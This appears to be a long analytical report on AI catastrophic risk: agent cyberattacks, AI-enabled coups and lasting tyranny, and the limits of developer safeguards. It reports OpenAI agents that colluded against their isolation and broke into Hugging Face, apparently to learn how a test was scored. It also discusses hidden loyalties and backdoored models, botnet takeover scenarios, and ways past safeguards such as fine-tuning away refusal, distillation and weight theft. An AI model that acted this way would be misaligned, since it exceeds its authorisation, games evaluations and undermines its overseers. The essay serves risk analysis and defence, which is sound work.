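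Agents have since become better at completing an attack without help. Britain's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to control completely, which is about 20 hours of work for an expert. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% chance of finishing would mean about 96% success at each step (0.963³² ≈ 0.3). Agents have not yet shown this kind of reliability over a long sequence in biology tests.

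Nobody was defending the simulated network, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result is therefore better evidence about poorly defended companies than about well-defended ones. OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra goes further because it concerns well-defended systems. But only one of the two ways to get that rating requires a model to plan and carry out an attack from a general goal, so the rating alone does not show that Astra has strong agency.

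The best evidence that large numbers of agents can work together is a July 2026 incident that no human attacker planned. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring worked.

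Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so this was not misuse, but it shows that hundreds of agents can share what they learn and direct their efforts at one target without a human manager. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until a week after the attack ended. A developer's records can help catch an attacker only if a person or program is monitoring them.

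### Could a swarm take over the internet?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei drew on the Hugging Face incident to warn that a more capable group of agents, misaligned in a similar way, could take over large parts of the internet within six to twelve months (Rai, *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*). They would do so through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that their owners cannot easily regain control of. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

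Amodei was describing agents that act against their developers' wishes. A human attacker who wanted the same result would need a swarm of agents that obeyed orders, and the computing power to run it. According to OpenAI, one in ten of its researchers had agent use worth $23,000 or more a day in October, at public prices. A year of use at $23,000 a day would cost about $8.4 million. A state or a successful criminal gang could afford that, but most lone attackers could not, unless they stole the computing power.

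Some of what the forecast requires has already happened. Agents have coordinated in groups of hundreds, broken into real companies and completed long attacks in simulation. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has said that today's systems cannot cause damage on the scale that may become possible, but that major incidents could come as early as 2027, which is close to Amodei's timing. In August, leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft joined dozens of organisations in warning that there might be only months left to strengthen defences.

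Breaking into one company is still much easier than holding a large part of the internet. Businesses, governments and network operators would all try to remove the agents, and they could use AI to do it. Most hijacked devices, such as home routers and cameras, are far too weak to run a leading model, so the agents would have to keep control of powerful servers that somebody could disconnect. A large botnet can also do less harm than its size suggests. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers from 2008 and survived on some of them for years, but its makers hardly used it.

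The forecast becomes more plausible if many systems share a weakness. In early December 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* that American security agencies had issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and that eight large companies were urging a rapid move to new forms of encryption. An attacker who could break a protection that almost everyone uses would not need a different method for each target, though everyone would also have the same reason to replace it quickly.

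Amodei's timetable is aggressive but not absurd. It depends on agents improving at defeating active defenders about as fast as they have improved at attacking undefended networks, and no public test has yet measured that. It will be clear by September 2027 whether he was right.

Even if he is right, the damage would be far below existential scale. The table assumes $500 billion, which is within his range.

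| Benchmark | Size | $500 billion as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk in SB 53 | $1 billion | 500 times |
| Catastrophic outcome in a 2026 survey of experts | $100 billion | 5 times |
| Global catastrophe (Bostrom and Ćirković) | $10 trillion | 5% |
| A year of world output | more than $110 trillion | less than 0.5% |
| Devastation of civilisation (Bostrom, 2019), lower limit | more than $550 trillion, or half of world output for ten years | less than 0.1% |

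For the survey in the second row, MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. According to Rai, the experts put the chance of AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks causing a catastrophe within five years at 12%, even with practical measures to prevent it. Damage of more than $100 billion or more than a million deaths was enough for an event to count as catastrophic. Amodei's botnet would therefore count, even though the world could recover from it.

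The same botnet could be much worse than the table implies, because it could kill people by shutting down hospitals or water supplies, and a dollar figure leaves out those deaths. But the deaths alone would not explain why nobody could ever repair the networks.

### What agents have shown, and what they haven't

Getting resources has the thinnest evidence of the six abilities that make up strong agency. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month. It found suppliers and answered customers, but it sold goods at a loss and told people to pay into an account that did not exist. A later version mostly stopped losing money, although staff could still talk it into bad deals. People stocked the shelves throughout. These were old models by the standards of late 2026, but running a shop is also much easier than running any operation an attacker would need to fund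 and hide.

| Ability | Closest public evidence | What nobody has publicly shown |
|---|---|---|
| Planning over months | Software tasks of about a working week | A varied project of several months with few interventions |
| Using tools | Attacking networks, programming laboratory robots | Physical work without people to prepare and load materials |
| Recovering from error | Correcting a program after an error message | Reliably noticing a result that looks right but isn't |
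| Getting resources | A small shop with mixed results | A steady income that pays for the agent's own work |
| Running many copies | About 700 agents attacking one company | Large groups that reliably catch one another's mistakes |
| Persistence | Research runs costing up to $10,000 | Steady progress after months of failure |

In cybersecurity, an agent can already do most of an operation for a skilled user, and can sometimes complete a long one alone against a network with no active defenders. No comparable agent exists in biology, where agents have done well on separate parts of a project, mostly those done on a computer, but people have always done the physical work between them. Biological weapons are a more plausible route to extinction than cyberattacks, so agents are further from strong agency in the field where it would add more to existential risk.

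That gives less protection against a trained biologist than against a novice. An agent that only planned, calculated and kept the project moving could already save a biologist a lot of work. It could not supply the new idea that a threat to all humanity would probably require. The weak results on METR's judgement tasks and on the unpublished problem in ABC-Bench are the most reassuring evidence available on this point.

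The physical gap could also close without better robots. Companies already sell experiments in automated laboratories, so an agent with money could order work that it cannot do itself. It would then depend on the employees who check orders and load the machines, and they may ask what an experiment is for.

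## Could a small group use strong agents to seize power permanently?

A group that wanted lasting control of the world would have to govern the world's people, though it would not have to find and kill those in every isolated community. Governing takes a great deal of labour, which rulers have always needed other people to supply. Strong agents could do that labour instead, so they could change this route to existential harm more than any other.

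### When is tyranny an existential harm?

Bostrom's and Ord's definitions cover a permanent tyranny because it would close off most of what humanity could become, even if the population never fell. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of how long institutions run by AI could last, defines an important feature of humanity's long-term future as "locked in" when it was uncertain before some moment and is largely settled afterwards. Extinction is one example, and a regime that nobody could ever remove would be another.

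Some people reasonably reserve the term "existential" for extinction, because people under a tyranny can still raise children, make music and hope for something better. Calling a regime an existential catastrophe is also partly a political judgement, since opponents of many governments would call their rule a disaster, while nobody could dispute that a species had died out. Permanence is not always bad, either. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that the methods that could make a tyranny permanent could also preserve democracy or enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction.

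A takeover is therefore existential only if it would last and life under it would be very bad. It is easy to believe that life would be very bad under rulers who took power by force and answer to nobody, but it is much less clear whether they could keep power forever.

### Soldiers, officials and workers who refuse

In March 1920 right-wing troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Senior officials ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike cut off transport and electricity. He gave up after four days. In August 1991 hard-line Soviet leaders planned an assault on the Russian parliament building, but an elite unit refused to carry it out and the coup collapsed.

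Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, and that dependence spreads some power through society. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. Agents that could do all these people's jobs would refuse an order only if someone had built them to. Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors.

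A president could press for military AI systems that obey him even when his orders are illegal. Even without robot soldiers, agents could help him by watching opponents, censoring the press and preparing prosecutions. The East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 citizens, while a government with capable agents might need very few people.

An AI system could have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve its owner or the public while secretly advancing one person's interests. The head of an AI company could build this loyalty into a system and then sell that system to the government. If AI systems did most of the work developing their successors, they could pass the loyalty on without any other human knowing. Researchers have already trained models to behave well until a particular cue appears, though those models had nothing like a long-term political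 plan.

**Exclusive access to the best capabilities.** A few people might control millions of copies of a system that surpassed human experts at strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which examines how companies use their systems before release, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next model. Without oversight, they gradually start using it to gain power for themselves. Such a group could also use the model to plant hidden loyalties that outsiders lacked the skill to find.

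Workers could lose their influence even if nobody plots to seize power. A general strike like the one that helped defeat the Kapp Putsch works only if the government needs the strikers. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but extreme outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy so much that democratic institutions break down.

### Why this route needs strong agency, and who could take it

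A few skilled people might cause a pandemic with an AI model that only gave them advice, because a pathogen spreads on its own once released. Keeping control of a government takes daily work, such as patrolling the streets, collecting taxes and detecting new plots, for as long as the regime lasts. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty alone. Even with excellent advice, a small group would need many of them to cooperate unless it had AI systems that could do their work for years. Today's best agents can complete about a week's worth of well-defined software work, which falls far short of that.

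A ruler wouldn't have to replace everyone with machines, though. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A ruler might therefore need only enough loyal machines to frighten everyone else.

Terrorists are badly placed to seize power with AI agents. They would have to steal a leading model, find the computing power to run it and get a whole country to obey them. Heads of state and generals already command people and weapons, and AI executives can use a new system before anyone outside the company knows what it can do. These people could attempt a takeover without wanting anyone dead, and some might sincerely believe they were protecting their country from a rival or a worse leader.

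### Slow armies, rival companies and old institutions

Armed forces adopt new technology slowly. Steckler (2026), a former army aviation officer, notes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that the US Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. He describes eight kinds of barrier to autonomous drones, including technical problems, habit and a weak industrial base. Russia and Ukraine make millions of uncrewed systems a year, but each one in use still needs at least one human pilot, who could refuse an order.

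Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to be cautious too, but think competition between countries could rush them into using autonomous weapons without proper safeguards. Steckler's analysis partly supports this. He thinks a total war with an equal opponent would lower most of the barriers, although some technical and industrial problems would remain. Such a war would also give a leader a good excuse to demand personal control.

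Even before any weapon becomes autonomous, software can also reduce the number of people a leader needs. Steckler cites an American intelligence official who said that older AI raised the number of targets processed in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. If the number of staff stayed the same, each person handled more than 50 times as many targets. Slow adoption is good evidence against a sudden coup by robots in the next few years, but weaker evidence against a gradual takeover by a leader who needs fewer and fewer people.

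Another objection is that several companies build leading models, so no single group has exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues reply that a government might merge the companies' projects, or that one company might pull far ahead once AI could do AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small lead could grow even if everyone followed the same path. Suppose a company's capability first doubles in four years, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, and a rival follows exactly one year behind. After four years the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as its rival. After seven years it is twice as capable, and nine months later almost five times.

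If every doubling took the same time, the ratio would never change. The argument therefore depends on each doubling taking less time than the last, which shortages of chips or electricity could prevent. Rivals could also copy the leader's methods or hire its staff. Competition offers protection today, but that protection could weaken quickly if AI began to speed up its own development much more than it does now.

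Strong institutions may offer more protection, since established democracies rarely suffer coups. But they depend on people to enforce their rules, and Davidson and colleagues think AI could replace those people. Institutions can also fail even when AI has replaced no one. Chin gives the example of Chile, where the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende in September 1973 and ended 46 years of democratic rule, although his coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36% to 44% only six months earlier. Chile was in a severe economic crisis, so the case doesn't show that stable democracies are fragile, but it does show that a long democratic record is not enough to protect a government if its armed forces turn against it.

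### Would the power last?

Like Kapp, Chile's dictator, General Augusto Pinochet, depended on people who could refuse him. In 1988 he lost a referendum on extending his rule, and the head of the air force publicly admitted the defeat before the government did. The other commanders refused to give Pinochet emergency powers, and he left the presidency in 1990.

A regime needs an extremely low annual risk of overthrow to last for a very long time. The table shows how long it takes before a regime is more likely than not to have fallen, assuming its chance of losing power is the same every year.

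| Chance of losing power each year | Years until a 50% chance of having fallen |
|---|---|
| 5% | 14 |
| 1% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 693 |
| 1 in 1.4 million | 1 million |

The Soviet Union lasted 69 years and Nazi Germany 12. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, which is long for a modern dictatorship but very short compared with the future humanity could lose.

Past regimes may be a poor guide, however, if agents could create a new kind of regime. *AGI and Lock-in* lists foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, and technological or social change among the past causes of instability. It argues that AI able to do every human job could remove most of them. Copies of the founder's aims, stored in many places and protected against errors, could outlive the founder. Loyal AI systems could watch anyone who might build a rival power. If a system's aims drifted as it learned, the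 regime could restore an earlier version or let many systems vote on what the founder would have wanted.

Suppose a new regime has a 5% chance of being so stable that it would almost certainly last 1,000 years, and a 95% chance of being an ordinary regime with a 2% risk of falling each year. Its overall chance of lasting 1,000 years is then about 5%, almost entirely because it might be the stable kind. Historical averages can't show how likely a new regime is to be that kind.

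*AGI and Lock-in* claims that such a regime is feasible, not that it is likely, and it assumes a solution to the problem of making AI reliably follow its intended aims, which nobody has found yet. A ruler who replaced his soldiers and officials with AI would have no people left to restrain it if it had other aims. Having several AI systems vote would not help if their aims had all drifted in the same direction.

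Controlling one country is also far from controlling the world. The study's claim about a regime lasting millions of years applies to one that most of the world's economic and military powers had set up together. A group that seized a single state would still face others with nuclear weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by acquiring scarce minerals and sites for power stations before others saw their value. Such a country could also use cyberattacks to take control of a rival's automated weapons, though a ruler with an automated army could lose it in the same way.

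A small group is therefore more likely to tyrannize one large country for decades than to control the world permanently, which would also require it to defeat or dominate every rival. Tyranny could still become permanent without a world ruler if every major state ended up with a regime that its own people could not remove.

### Altman's warning

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that one possible path led to "a world where power is concentrated, decisions are opaque" (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). He added that AI laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

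Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he also said no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose a worldview on everyone else. He warned that anyone who claimed to be the only trustworthy steward of AI could use that belief "to justify almost anything else".

That describes a more plausible motive for a takeover than simple greed. Altman also runs one of the few companies whose leaders could attempt one, so his warning matters less than whether anything would stop him or a successor from ignoring it. According to Rai, the survey of 272 experts mentioned earlier also placed concentration of power among the five risks with the highest expected severity between 2025 and 2030. That category is much broader than coups, though, and the experts were not estimating the chance of permanent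 tyranny.

### Rules, audits and shared access

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train their systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone build hidden loyalties into AI or evade security. They want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person controls enough of it to stage a coup. If these rules worked, an agent could refuse an illegal order as a soldier can, and it would have no career or family for a ruler to threaten.

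The law doesn't always settle whom to obey. Two candidates may both claim to have won an election, or a parliament may vote to give up its own powers, as Germany's did in March 1933. An agent that decided such questions for itself could be dangerous in another way, because it might override the people in charge of it, which developers also want to prevent. Del Pinal and colleagues found this conflict between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse in their experiments. As a compromise, an agent could stop work when authority is in doubt instead of choosing a side, although an attacker might then create doubt on purpose.

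AI systems need to be audited for hidden loyalties, because a system that has one may follow every rule until that loyalty matters. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that auditors who could only examine a model's behaviour seldom detected loyalties planted for the test, while checks of the training data were much more reliable. Davidson and colleagues recommend that auditors examine the data and training code as well as the finished model. They also want security that holds against a company's own senior executives, who are usually trusted under ordinary company security.

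Sharing access would prevent one group from having the best capabilities to itself. If a legislature, the courts and outside auditors had agents as good as the president's, they would have a better chance of noticing what he was doing. In July 2026 Sam Altman proposed an American-led international forum that would share the technology with countries and companies that followed its rules (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). This could spread access beyond one country, though the United States might have a large say in who qualified.

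Wider access also gives more people a chance to misuse a model for other purposes, including making biological weapons. Developers could reduce this conflict by sharing capabilities with selected institutions instead of the public, and only the capabilities those institutions need. For example, a parliamentary committee that oversees the army doesn't need help with virology.

A leader determined to take power could try to remove all these protections first. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but reply that the leader could not remove some of them alone, such as limits that a supplier builds into its systems. They also think some leaders would consider a coup only if they saw an easy opportunity. Even ambitious leaders have a reason to agree to such limits early, while none can be sure who would win.

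## Can developers keep dangerous capabilities from attackers?

A company that sells a capable AI model to the public has to keep some of the model's abilities from some customers, usually without knowing who they are or what they want. Safeguards work fairly well against a novice who asks a chatbot for something plainly dangerous, but less well against a patient expert or an agent that carries out a project as thousands of small tasks. Most safeguards stop working once anyone can download the model's weights, which are its trained parameters.

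### Refusal and missing knowledge

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests by rewarding refusals, then repeat the training with harmful requests that still worked after the last round. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper said the best versions of this process use more than a million hours of computing on specialised chips. But a model has little information beyond the conversation, and someone developing a vaccine may ask for the same help as someone developing a weapon. By late 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

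In one respect, stronger agents might be better at refusing harmful requests. Someone who hands over a whole project has to describe its aim or invent a false one, and an agent that works on it for months has many chances to notice that a false aim doesn't match the work. A novice would need to hand over the project this way, but a trained biologist could ask for help with narrow tasks and keep the purpose private. Refusal is therefore least effective against skilled attackers, who could do the most harm.

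Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. Casper recommends this because a model that can help with legitimate virology can probably also help with harmful experiments, and training it to refuse doesn't remove that ability. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained fairly small language models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Compared with models trained on unfiltered data, these models did much worse on questions about those threats and about as well on other subjects.

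But the models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt. An agent that can search the scientific literature could find much of that information itself, so filtering will protect less as agents get better at research. Filtering would still keep a model from gaining the broad familiarity that comes from training on thousands of papers, which a few search results may not replace.

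### Anthropic's biology classifiers

Models sometimes fail to refuse harmful requests, so developers add separate classifiers that screen conversations. The best-documented example is Anthropic's system for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Anthropic's tests had shown that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so the company chose to block almost all biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while it refined the safeguards.

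The classifier is a smaller model that checks users' requests and Fable's output for restricted biology. If it finds any, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic's staff write a "constitution", a set of rules about what to allow and what to block, and develop the classifier's training data from it. They draw the boundary wider than the dangerous material, so the classifier also blocks some questions that are very likely harmless. In an earlier safeguards plan, Anthropic also described slower, more powerful classifiers that check for signs that someone has got past the real-time ones.

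Even an accurate classifier will block mostly innocent people, because attackers are rare. Suppose users send a million biology questions a day and 10 of them come from would-be attackers. A classifier that catches 9 of the 10 and blocks 1% of the rest will stop about 10,000 innocent questions, or more than 1,000 for every dangerous one it catches.

Fable's classifier was much stricter at first. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers at the launch. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

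In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules, with advice from outside experts, and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Fable could now help people with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework, and give doctors more help with clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable remained of little use to professional biologists. In November, Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. If Fable 5.1 blocked as often as the updated Fable 5, biology blocks had fallen by about 91% since launch.

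These figures show how much easier the model became for honest users to use. The risk depends on how many dangerous requests get through, and Anthropic has not published a comparable figure for those. It says the August classifier still "generally" blocks harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve either medicine or weapons), and that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. Both statements may well be true, since letting the model explain a blood test doesn't help an attacker. But the safety margin existed because nobody could say exactly where the danger began, and narrowing it leaves less room for mistakes.

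Falling back from Fable to Opus 5 also leaves some of the danger in place. Opus 5 was capable enough to draft the poxvirus application that Anthropic reported in September, so the fallback withholds only the additional help that Fable could have given.

### What blocked research costs

Strict blocking can delay new medical treatments as well as annoy users. Suppose it prevents a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that would kill 10 million people. That saves 1,000 lives a year on average. If the treatment delays caused more deaths than that, blocking would do more harm than good by this measure. About 60 million people die each year, so even a very small delay to medical progress could cause more than 1,000 deaths a year.

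The numbers are invented, and blocking one model may delay research very little, because scientists can use other models and older methods. The calculation also counts only a recoverable pandemic. A 1-in-10-million yearly chance of extinction would add another 800 expected deaths a year, and anyone who shares Parfit's view of extinction would give it far more weight than that. The case for strict blocking is therefore strongest for the few kinds of research that might lead to an unprecedented pathogen, and weak for most of biology.

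Classifiers also cost money to run. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic's account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some models, and a company competing on price might prefer to save that money.

Safeguards can also fail outright. According to HLTH (2026), a health-industry news and events company, an Amazon research report described ways to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The US government imposed temporary restrictions under export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored access around the start of July and worked with Amazon and the authorities to strengthen the model's protection.

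### Long projects made of ordinary tasks

Agents make screening harder because most of the work in a harmful project looks harmless. A novice might ask a chatbot one revealing question, whereas an agent on a long project exchanges thousands of messages about files, prices and schedules. Anthropic encountered this problem in a Russian operation that used Claude to help buy goods, probably for government and defence customers. The company said such activity is particularly hard to identify because each supplier search or request for a quote looks mundane.

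A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude at once to write guidance software for rockets, with separate copies for coding, research and review. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all, partly because no single session showed the full purpose. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. The weapons were conventional and the group already had engineering skills, but a biological project could also consist largely of ordinary tasks.

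False alarms also become a bigger problem with agents. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless messages, someone who asks ten questions has about a 1% chance of being interrupted, while an agent that exchanges 1,000 messages has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A developer who wants honest customers' agents to finish long projects therefore has a strong reason to make the classifier less sensitive, or to act only when several messages together look suspicious.

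Companies can monitor a user's activity over time for such patterns. Investigators can then ban the account, warn other companies and tell the authorities. Casper thinks good monitoring of what users ask, what the model answers and what an agent does over many steps would miss very few harmful actions. That is a reasonable hope if the whole project passes through one company, but less so if an attacker's agent uses several companies' services and each sees only a fragment.

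The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, says in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that an agent combined with a biological design tool may have abilities that do not appear when evaluators test either one alone. The agent's developer might therefore underestimate what a customer could do with both.

Monitoring also requires a company to keep customers' messages, which many businesses don't want. Anthropic keeps most business customers' messages for 30 days for safety monitoring, which is short compared with a project that takes years, and it has agreed to keep nothing from some customers. It is testing a system that does the monitoring on the customer's own storage. Until eligible customers adopt it, they can continue without any retention, and investigators will have much less evidence about how they use the models.

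Bans often come after an attacker has had some help. By the time Anthropic banned the Yemeni group, the group had built simulation software that no longer needed Claude.

### Vetted users

Trusted access reduces the number of people who can reach the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals versions of its models, including Mythos, with looser restrictions on biology. Anthropic developed its biology access programme for Mythos 5.1 with the US government. OpenAI has a similar scheme for selected institutions that already have contracts with it. According to its *Life science research special access program*, OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety, security and intended use of the model. Approved users then get more detail on dual-use questions, though the models still block some answers.

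Limiting how many people have access helps even if the vetting is poor. If one person in a million wants to kill on a huge scale, a public model with 100 million users would have about 100 such users, while a group of 10,000 approved scientists would have about a 1% chance of including one. But the approved scientists would be far more able to make a weapon than most public users. The army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would presumably have passed any check of his credentials.

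These schemes also favour people at large, well-known institutions. A good virologist at a small university may have to wait longer than one at a drug company, and a scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its models cannot apply at all. Those scientists have some reason to use a less protected model.

People can also gain unauthorised access to a model. The Next Web reports that a few contractors at outside companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, which they used for purposes beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks they could access Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained the problem within 90 minutes. There is no sign that anyone used the access for a weapon. Many copies of a strong agent could do years' worth of work in two weeks, so a similar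 leak could give an attacker far more than two weeks of answers from a chatbot.

### Theft and imitation

Classifiers, monitoring and vetting depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model elsewhere without these safeguards. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, would take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

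In 2024 researchers at RAND, led by Sella Nevo, set out five levels of security for model weights, ranging from one that would stop amateurs to one that would stop the most capable state operations. They thought companies could not reach the highest level without help from national security agencies. Most of the protection comes from letting fewer people and machines access the weights and from limiting how much data can leave the system.

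A lone attacker who stole a leading model would still need expensive servers to run it at full strength, so theft would mainly benefit states and well-funded criminals. A state that already employs expert biologists would gain an unrestricted model.

Stronger agents could help thieves steal model weights. The Harvard Gazette reports that agents from four American companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026, though nobody had set out to steal weights with them. Developers can use the same abilities to find and repair their own weaknesses first, but a thief needs only one serious weakness that they missed.

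An attacker without a leading model's weights may still be able to copy much of its ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The copy can lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic says people do this to Claude on an industrial scale. Help Net Security reports that techniques in Fable 5.2 reduced the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. To collect as much as before, distillers would need 10 to 100 times as many requests, which would cost more and be easier to notice.

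### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights on purpose. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, contrasts these open-weight models with hosted ones, which a developer can update, restrict or withdraw, and whose users it can monitor. Because Fable 5 was hosted, Anthropic could suspend it for everyone while it worked on the flaw, but no one can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded copies.

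| Safeguard | After the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Remains until someone trains it away |
| Classifiers | Work only if the person running the model chooses to use them |
| Account monitoring | Ends, because people can run the model on their own computers |
| Trusted access | Ends, because anyone can copy the model |
| Removal of dangerous data | Remains until someone supplies what is missing |
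| Protection from theft | Has no further purpose |

Trained refusal is easy to remove because it changes how a model responds to a request more than what the model knows. Casper puts the cost of retraining an open-weight model to remove refusals, or to sharpen harmful abilities, at hundreds or at most a few thousand dollars. Many attackers would not have to pay that, since he says the largest site for sharing models has about 15,000 versions that other users have altered and that are meant to refuse nothing.

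Open-weight models lag the best closed ones by about six months, according to Casper. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate of six months to a year from the research institute Epoch AI. On those figures, an open-weight model as capable as Fable 5 would appear between December 2026 and June 2027. Casper expects an open-weight model with the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026.

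These lags are in general ability, and the lag in biology could differ. Some open-weight models have already matched closed ones on particular tests. Zhang mentions a DeepSeek model from December 2025 that performed about as well as Google's Gemini 3 Pro on many reasoning tests.

Even a short lag temporarily makes agents much less capable than the leading ones. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's recent data suggest, agents six months behind would manage tasks about a third as long, and agents a year behind about a tenth as long. But if a closed model is the first to have strong agency and the lag stays the same, an open-weight model will have it within a year. Safeguards on closed models would then protect the world for only months, because attackers could wait for the open-weight model.

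### Can developers make safeguards that last?

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive changes to the model, with mixed success. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues trained models to make harmful knowledge hard to restore. Later that year, Qi and colleagues showed that small changes to the test could defeat this defence and a similar one. A safeguard that works against the attacks its developers anticipated may therefore fail against others.

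Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has been harder to undo than earlier defences. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as those defences had withstood. Someone who wanted to restore the missing knowledge would therefore have to collect specialised data and pay for a longer training run. This might stop a novice, but probably not a state laboratory, and it doesn't prevent an agent from looking the information up.

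OpenAI examined the problem before it published the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to Zhang, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, then OpenAI's best closed model, on a test of tacit knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Other leading open-weight models did about as well. OpenAI concluded that publishing the model could add new biological capabilities to those already available, but still published it.

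Developers often judge a model release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of models already available. This makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model does little good if people can download an equally capable one for free. But it works badly over a series of releases, because small increases add up. If ten releases each score two points higher than the last, public capability rises by 20 points, even if each release looked unimportant when its developer approved it.

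### The case for openness

Open-weight models also make it harder for a small group to seize power through exclusive control of the best AI, because anyone can run them and no company or government can switch them off. Hospitals can use them without sending patients' records to anyone, and researchers without much money can study how they work inside. Much of the work on tamper resistance relies on such access.

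Supporters also argue that openness helps defenders, because more people can look for flaws and fix them. This is plausible for software, since a company can distribute a repair to millions of computers in days. But Zhang notes that even in software an attacker needs only one weakness, and an early poll of experts suggested that attackers may have the advantage in the short term. The argument is much weaker for biology, because nobody can distribute immunity to a new disease in days and some people would never get a vaccine.

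Most uses of AI have nothing to do with dangerous biology, so a developer could publish a model that is good at translation or programming but lacks expert virology skills. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a scale between open and closed release, where developers release only as much of a model as a rigorous risk assessment supports. For instance, vetted research groups might get the weights first, and the public later or never.

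This scale is a better idea than treating every open-weight model alike, but it depends on tests that can show a model is safe enough to publish. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor quoted by Zhang, told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A developer that misjudges a closed model can add a safeguard the next day, but it cannot undo the release of an open-weight model. The scale would also bind only the developers who adopted it, and *Beyond the Binary* finds large differences in safety practice between companies and between countries.

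### Where the Belfer Center expects an attack to come from

In October 2026, Casper and his co-authors at Harvard's Belfer Center published a "pre-mortem", in which they imagined a future terrorist attack that used AI and considered what would have caused it. The imagined attack caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. They think the attackers would probably have used either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

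Casper reasons that a developer who uses every available safeguard on a closed model can make it very secure, though not perfectly so. Attackers would then do better to look elsewhere. He thinks such an attack is a credible risk within months or a year or two, if not already. He is less certain about biological and chemical attacks than about cyberattacks, because researchers publish less about them and no major incident has happened.

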